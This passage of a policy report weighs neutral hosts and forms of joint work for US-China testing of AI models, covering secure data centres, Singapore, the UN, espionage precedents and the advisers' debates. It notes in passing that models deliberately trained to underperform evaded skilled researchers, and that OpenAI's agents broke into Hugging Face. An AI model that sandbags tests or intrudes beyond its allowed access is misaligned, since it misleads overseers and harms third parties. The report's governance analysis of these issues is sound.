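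A host that only certifies results needs the least access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors could watch a developer's tests if no sufficiently secure chip is available. The inspectors would need to be very good, since skilled researchers have failed to identify models deliberately trained to underperform.

### Plans for a shared data centre

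*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed design, for a data centre that would let one state prove to another that it was keeping an agreement on AI. The data centre could also house a safety test. A neutral institution would run it, preferably in a country not closely aligned with either side. Both rivals would inspect the hardware and keep monitoring it, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might also have the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if it feared an attack.

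Under these rules, the rivals have to trust the host with less, but the host could still seize the building by force, turn away staff or equipment, and monitor the signals the building emits. Harack and colleagues suggest building several centres in different countries, so that no host could win concessions by threatening to close one. But if each centre held its own copy of a model, there would be more copies to guard.

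Some answers need a human judge, who will remember the material afterwards. In this design, experts would read the material inside the building and send out one bit for each judgement, such as pass or fail. Harack and colleagues mention signalling with flags that people could watch from far outside. The experts might then be banned for some years from working for any state or leading AI company. In an extreme case, they might live and work on an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

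They think construction could plausibly start immediately, but they say nobody has publicly shown how to solve the main security problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of a similar centre as medium and gives a range of one to six years. It adds that, with enough political will, simpler measures, such as using staff who have little contact with the outside world, could substitute for better chips.

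The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists data centres that the parties build and guard together. It notes that a third party everyone trusts is hard to find. Independent scientists wrote the brief, and it does not state the UN's position.

Governments do not seem to have taken up the idea. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), a report on the US-Chinese talks that September, mentions no host. On 24 November a group of American, Chinese and other researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to check commitments on AI. They conclude that finding practical arrangements that both sides accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities.

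### Singapore

Singapore has the best record of any candidate. It led two of the safety network's joint exercises, has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, and ran one of the sealed tests of Google's Gemini model in August 2026. It has also tried to build a market for outside testers. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* describes a pilot in which the government matched testing companies with firms that use AI in real products. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda from a 2025 conference there, includes tools for third-party audits among its priorities, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*.

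All this shows that Singapore can organise tests and that people from both countries will work with it. But there is no public record of Singapore ever having to guard the weights of a leading closed model against a determined state, so its ability to do that is unproven.

Singapore's leaders want to stay on good terms with both the United States and China. *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (Yew, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, discussing business on a visit to China in November 2026, said he wanted companies to be able to test and use both American and Chinese technology in Singapore. Two months earlier, his foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had called at the UN for rigorous testing before deployment and perhaps a new international body to set technical standards, but *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar,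 2026) mentions no offer to host tests.

The closest thing to a Chinese proposal is a commentary on a Fudan University website. It recommends joint testing beyond the existing network, in groups that might include Singapore, China and Britain. The commentary does not commit any of the three governments.

Singapore is finding it harder to balance between China and the United States. China has invited it to join the World AI Cooperation Organisation, while the United States leads a rival coalition called Pax Silica. Singapore's government was still considering the invitation in September, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Two months later, the United States put Singapore on a list of countries with a higher-than-normal risk of passing AI chips to China.

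### Switzerland and the United Nations

Switzerland is an obvious candidate because it is neutral and has long hosted talks, including the official US-Chinese meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024. It also has technical skill, as Swiss universities trained an open-weight model, Apertus, on the national supercomputer in Lugano. Outsiders have suggested that Switzerland could host a test of a rival's closed model, but there is no sign that it has offered to do so.

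A host's neutrality also depends on whether the rivals accept it as neutral. After Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, Moscow refused to let Swiss diplomats represent Ukraine's interests in Russia, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. Beijing could raise a similar objection if Switzerland adopted Western measures against China.

The United Nations has the broadest membership, and a related agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), already has a laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, that analyses samples collected by nuclear inspectors. The samples are coded so that the analysts do not know which country each one came from. An AI host could code test questions in the same way to hide their country of origin. Balakrishnan named the IAEA as one model for an AI body. *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall,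 2026) also calls for an international AI agency.

No international agency exists yet to host the tests, and agreeing on one could take years. The UN held its first global dialogue on governing AI in Geneva in July 2026, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes China's plans for a separate institution. UN control would not keep spies out, as the CIA showed when it infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

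### Independent evaluators

Private evaluators have more experience with leading models than any UN body. METR spent six days inside OpenAI after the break-in of July 2026, and AVERI graded Gemini's answers in the August pilot. OpenMined has come closest to acting as a neutral host, in a 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's institute that *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes. But the two sides were friendly and had no real secrets at stake.

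METR and AVERI are independent of the developers, but both are American and subject to American law. A Chinese institute that gave METR secret questions would have to assume that a court or an intelligence agency could demand them. METR can test China's open-weight models without permission, and has published results for models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but no Chinese developer is known to have given it access to a closed model. METR could be a credible witness for the American side, perhaps paired with a Chinese evaluator, but Beijing would probably not accept it as the only host.

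### An institute in Austria and a Swiss cipher firm

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis opened in 1973 at Laxenburg, near Vienna. Scientists from the Soviet and Western blocs worked there on shared problems such as energy, food and pollution. Its members were scientific academies and similar bodies, not governments. The first director, Howard Raiffa, was American, and a Soviet official, Dzhermen Gvishiani, chaired the council.

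In the early 1980s Western officials accused Soviet staff at the institute of spying. The Reagan administration stopped paying for American membership in 1982. The allegations were probably only part of the reason, because the administration was also cutting budgets and distrusted scientific exchange with Moscow in general. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society, took over the membership, and the institute survived.

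The institute shows that a neutral host can survive a period of bad relations between its main members, but its task was easier than an AI host's would be because its research on energy and food involved few secrets. A spy there could mostly collect contacts and general knowledge. A spy at a host that held the weights of a leading model could steal something far more valuable. An AI host would also need an income that neither rival could cut off, such as several years' funding paid in advance.

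Crypto AG is the more worrying precedent. This Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, many of which presumably felt safer buying from a neutral state. In 2020 *The Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies weakened many of the machines so that they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in 1993 and the CIA in 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known of the agencies' involvement since 1993.

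The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. The victims were mostly governments that lacked the skill to find the flaws or were not suspicious enough to look for them. The United States and China are both skilled and suspicious, so a host could win their trust only by letting them examine its equipment themselves. A government's promise of neutrality would not be enough, because part of the Swiss state knew about the flaws and kept quiet.

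### Export rules and dependence on chips

A neutral host's staff could break American law by running the tests. Under an order like the one issued in June 2026, a Swiss technician would need an export licence to run an American model for a test. The Commerce Department could refuse or withdraw that licence, which would give the US government control over who worked for the host. Chinese law could create the same problem for tests of a closed Chinese model, because China also restricts technology exports.

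Chip supply is a more lasting problem. A host would probably run an American model on American chips, and new American rules make Singapore's supply less certain. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that exporters will need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule takes effect 90 days after its official publication. Data centres in Singapore will also have to check whether Chinese companies own their clients, directly or indirectly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt, so the easiest place in Singapore to run a large test might be an American company's data centre. A Chinese institute would have little reason to consider that neutral.

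Singapore's government quickly tried to reassure Washington that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, as Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Wong said his government could help the United States check how companies used the chips. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, responded on 1 December that he wanted Singapore to set the standard for trusted AI data centres, according to Garekar (2026) in *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. But he also said Washington needed to know who could use the chips from abroad. American checks of that kind would make a Singaporean host more acceptable to Washington but less acceptable to Beijing.

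Britain's experience with Huawei suggests that this kind of dependence can be decisive. Harack and colleagues mention Huawei as a company that lets governments examine its source code in tightly controlled rooms. From 2010, a Huawei-owned centre in Banbury checked the company's equipment for security flaws under the supervision of British officials. In 2020 Britain nevertheless banned mobile operators from buying new Huawei equipment for 5G networks. The immediate reason was that American sanctions had cut Huawei off from chips, so British officials no longer thought they could properly check its future products, even though the centre was still operating.

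### Spies, and the bill after a leak

A neutral host would be an attractive target because it might hold secrets from both sides. In April 2018, Dutch officials caught four Russian intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside the headquarters of the global chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. The Dutch said the men planned to travel next to a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, that tests samples for the watchdog. The laboratory had recently examined the poison used against the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. Russian intelligence was evidently willing to attack a laboratory in a neutral country because of its test results.

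American officials suspect that a former top executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, is a Chinese spy. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating the company. The suspicion is unproven, but it could make it harder for Singapore to persuade American developers that their models would be safe there.

If a model leaked, the developer would want compensation. Suppose a model cost $200 million to train and each test carried a 1 percent risk of theft. The expected loss would be $2 million per test, which two governments could easily cover. But that figure leaves out the harm criminals might do with the model, and no insurer could put a reliable limit on that harm.

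The developer would also have to prove that the copy came from the host and not from its own servers. The developer could make tiny changes to some of the weights in the host's copy, which would let it trace a stolen copy back to the host. A thief who noticed the changes could obscure them by training the model further.

Suing the host might be impossible as well. The UN is immune from lawsuits unless it waives its immunity. American courts dismissed claims from Haitian cholera victims for this reason, although UN peacekeepers had brought the disease to Haiti. A state can also claim immunity for many of its official acts. The developer would therefore need the host's promise to accept arbitration, and preferably money set aside for damages, before it sent the weights.

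### What a host would leave unsolved

A neutral host would help most against copying. The rival's testers would never handle the model, and if they received only scores, they would have no answers to train on. The host could also protect the testers' questions and stop either side from quietly changing the rules partway through. If a test needs only query access, the developer can get much of this protection by keeping the weights and using the host as a go-between. Moving the weights to the host makes sense only when the questions are too secret for the developer to see, and even then the weights would be at greater risk of theft than in an ordinary test.

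A neutral host would do little to prevent capability mapping. A rival can learn a lot just from being told that a model passed a threshold, as in the example where this raised the odds to 74 to 1. A trusted host might make this leak worse. Beijing could dismiss a score published by an American company as marketing or deception, but it would have much less reason to doubt one from a host whose equipment Chinese experts had inspected.

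The two sides could ask the host to give the detailed results only to the model's developer and tell the rival only that the test had taken place. That would keep the model's abilities secret, but the rival would not get the reassurance or warning it had joined the test for.

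## Which joint work have rivals and their advisers judged acceptable?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for serious incidents. Neither had publicly proposed testing the other's models. Most outside advisers want the two countries to share some of their procedures or testing methods as well, but they disagree about which ones are safe to share.

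### Four risks and four kinds of work

The most systematic answer comes from Bucknall and colleagues. They ask whether working together on a subject could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They apply these questions to four kinds of work:

- Verification research looks for ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it.
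- Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents or for deciding when a model poses too much risk.
- Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use.
- Evaluations are the tests themselves and the methods behind them.

The table condenses their reasoning.

| Risk | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI everywhere | Low, since it mostly confirms known claims | Low, since it records existing practice | Some, since general tools also speed up other research | Low, though developers may chase a hard benchmark |
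| Helping a rival catch up | Low if both sides already know the claims | Minimal | Some, but both sides get the same tools | High for elicitation methods |
| Exposing secrets | Possible, for example about chips and site security | Low if the two sides avoid security details | Depends on what national systems it builds on | High for hacking, low for false or biased answers |
| Giving a chance to do harm | A hidden way to cheat the check | No direct chance | Backdoors and misuse of shared computers | Low for benchmarks, higher for joint tests |

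Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals could work together more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols are the simplest case, because the two sides write down what both already know. Verification can work similarly, since an inspector only has to confirm a claim the other side has made. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, member states let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

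The argument for joint work on verification is weaker than the one for protocols. Designing a check on the chips in a data centre may require detailed knowledge of the hardware, and a rival that helps design the check could build in a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws. That would make a backdoor harder to hide but would not stop inspectors from learning about the data centre.

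Some work in the harder categories seems safer than the rest of its category. Rivals would reveal little by sharing software for running tests or a test for biased answers in many languages. Bucknall and colleagues say that rivals need not avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations. They also describe a project against theft, in which rivals would write common standards for guarding model weights while each kept its own defences secret. Countries already do this with encryption standards.

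Bucknall and colleagues based their ratings on argument and historical examples rather than measurement. They did not count leaks from past projects, and they left the benefits of cooperation for later research, so a government could not use the ratings alone to decide whether a project is worth its risk. The ratings also come from one side of the rivalry, since none of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution.

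### Where the advisers disagree

RAND's January 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* considers it safer to avoid technical subjects altogether, because many safety techniques also make models more useful. Training a model on human ratings can teach it American values or those of the Chinese Communist Party. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips. The commentary suggests discussing risk-management procedures, incident reporting, danger thresholds ("red lines") and how to run a safety institute instead.

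RAND also warns that making a technology safer can encourage people to take more risks with it. If American help made Chinese AI somewhat more reliable, China might put it into weapons before it was reliable enough. American officials similarly worried that Pakistan might keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks on them. This objection is separate from spying and could apply even to some non-technical help.

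One counterargument is that Chinese researchers will find most of the same techniques anyway. RAND replies that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. That is a good reason to protect methods in fields where American models are well ahead, such as hacking, but a poor reason to protect methods that Chinese developers already use.

RAND's rule would exclude most verification research, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the easier subjects for joint work. RAND treats technical depth as a warning sign in itself, while Bucknall and colleagues judge each project by what it would reveal. Two of Bucknall's co-authors work at RAND, so the disagreement is not between institutions.

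Guest and Williams take a position closer to RAND's in their 2024 paper on unofficial talks, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Bucknall and colleagues cite their suggestion that countries share "best practices and lessons learned from AI regulation efforts". Guest and Williams also warn that the choice of subject can itself be revealing.

A July 2026 Brookings commentary proposes more technology sharing than RAND does, but less diplomacy. It suggests that government experts exchange testing protocols, red-teaming techniques and ways of keeping models contained. It lists hacking and weapons first among the risks, although Bucknall and colleagues consider tests in these fields the most sensitive. The commentary does not explain how experts could exchange such techniques without helping the other side improve its models.

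Brookings wants each country to decide on its own precautions and tell the other about them, without negotiating. Red lines might follow later, once some trust has returned. RAND is comfortable with discussing red lines because a threshold reveals little technology, while Brookings is wary of them because agreeing on one would look like arms control. These are different risks, so a government could follow both pieces of advice by discussing possible thresholds without trying to agree on any.

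Asia Society is more concerned with who would do the work. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who can test models have little power and the officials in charge lack the skills to do it. In April 2026, for example, the White House pushed out the new head of CAISI, the American testing body, four days after he started. He was a former Anthropic researcher. China has the same problem, with many ministries involved and none clearly in charge. Even a project that leaks nothing could fail because neither side has anyone who can both understand the results and act on them.

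Asia Society also disagrees with Brookings about where to start. It considers hacking especially sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure and the dispute over distillation. It thinks biological and nuclear risks might be easier to start with, since neither government wants terrorists or other states to gain biological or nuclear weapons.

However, the material remains just as secret when rivals share an interest. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, and they could hardly show their test questions to Chinese officials. The laboratories might be able to share the general design of a filter they built with Anthropic to recognise dangerous nuclear questions, because other American developers are already receiving the method.

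### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Advisers disagree about why so little came of the meeting. According to Brookings, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted to politics and trade. Asia Society says the meeting lacked any technical expertise. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a regional department of the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. This fits Asia Society's account better, but it does not show who else attended. The talks lapsed when the American administration changed.

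Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments. The US government had not issued a matching statement when Asia Society wrote its briefing.

After meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a system would require the two sides only to admit that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first.

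Xi's visit to Washington ended five days later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had produced no formal AI agreement, but each government then published its own summary of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. They promise a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by or in November. The American text uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one uses "AI", because Trump dislikes the usual term. Neither quoted passage defines an incident. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

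The channel may not work in a crisis. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November 2026, public statements did not specify who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan also leaves out private companies, which would usually be first to know that a model had caused trouble.

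Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The news aggregator BigGo Finance reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but neither government seems to have published a list of them.

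The clearest result came the next day, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. A week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

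It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place separately from the leaders' meeting. In a photo caption on 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the round as due that month. The caption accompanied Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

### Was joint testing ever on the agenda?

There is no public sign that the US and China have judged joint AI testing acceptable. The closest statement came from Bessent, who said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026). That would mean comparing methods, with each country testing its own models.

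Chinese sources describe a different agenda. Before the November round, Yuyuantantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, spoke to people involved on the Chinese side of the negotiations and listed three subjects that could move forward (华尔街见闻, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). They were a common way of classifying risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control over a model; rules for reporting incidents; and a larger role for China and other countries in discussions about AI. The post does not mention testing, though a common classification would help two governments that later wanted to compare test results.

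Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. These duties might well include testing, but each government could enforce them at home without admitting foreign testers. The two sides may have a confidential agenda that is more ambitious than anything they have announced, but there is no public evidence of this.

### Five options, from least to most exposing

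The table ranks five kinds of joint work by how much they would normally reveal to a rival, but the details can change the order. For example, a full report on an accident with an unreleased model could reveal more than a test score for a model already on sale.

| Option | Advisers' views | The governments' public position |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging incident reports | RAND favours discussing reporting rules, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an incident | Agreed to set up a channel |
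| Agreeing on test methods | Brookings is in favour, while RAND is wary of technical methods | The United States expects an exchange, but China's summary does not mention one |
| Testing the same open-weight model in parallel | Bucknall and colleagues see little risk if the subject is harmless | No announced plan |
| Exchanging scores | Bucknall and colleagues see a benefit in building on each other's results | No announced plan |
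| Querying each other's closed models | Bucknall and colleagues warn about privileged access, and Brookings would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda | No announced plan |

An honest incident report can reveal to a rival that a model has a weakness or that a secret model exists. If OpenAI had alerted China through a shared reporting channel in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing could have learned how well unreleased American models can hack and how poorly OpenAI had isolated them. The best reply to this concern is that a first alert only has to cover which systems are in danger and how to protect them, and can leave out the cause. The victim may also publish the news first, as Hugging Face did.

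Yuyuantantian wants the rules to cover deadlines and what happens if one side fails to report. Deadlines would reveal little, but penalties would be harder because each government would need a way to discover incidents the other hadn't reported, which could mean looking inside the other country's companies.

The prompts and software that testers use to bring out a model's full abilities can also help a rival build a better product. The two sides can avoid most of this risk by agreeing on what a test must establish and letting each country choose its own techniques. They could specify which abilities to measure, how many attempts to allow and how to record failures. They could also set a separate threshold for alarm, because the existing American one is classified.

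Some objections have little to do with secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies often use international standards to promote their own interests, and that China has held foreign firms to standards that its own companies shaped. They add that the most influential standards bodies work well despite this.

**Parallel tests of an open-weight model.** An open-weight model is already public, so the remaining objection is that testing it together could reveal the testers' methods. Teams that compare their work closely enough to explain a difference in scores will see some of each other's prompts and software. They can reveal less by using public questions on a harmless subject and a model from a third country, such as one from France's Mistral. The network of safety institutes has already run exercises of this kind.

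The results would also make later comparisons more useful. Suppose the American team scores the model at 80 percent and the Chinese team scores it at 70. Until the teams can explain the difference, a ten-point gap between an American and a Chinese closed model, each tested at home, would mean very little.

**Exchanging scores.** If each government tests its own country's closed models and sends the other the results, neither side's testers need access to the other's models. The scores still help a rival map the other country's AI capabilities, and a dishonest government could send false scores and receive honest ones in return.

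Starting with models already on sale answers much of both objections. A rival can already test those models itself, so sharing an honest score reveals little, and the rival could detect a false one. For unreleased models, the two sides could report only that a model had crossed an agreed threshold. This would reveal less than a full score, but the other side could not independently check it.

Querying closed models carries the full risks of copying and capability mapping. The best defence is again to use only models already on sale, with a limit on queries and a full log, so that the test reveals little more than a paid account would.

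Testing the public version would not be worth much, because its safeguards would hide many of the abilities that the testers want to measure. Switching the safeguards off, or offering a model before release, would make the test more useful but would also strengthen the objection to it. Running the test on a sealed computer could hide the model's answers, but the result would still be revealed. The only remaining reply to the objection is that the warning a test provides may be worth the exposure. Brookings does not make that argument, and it quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive" in Washington, even for defensive purposes.
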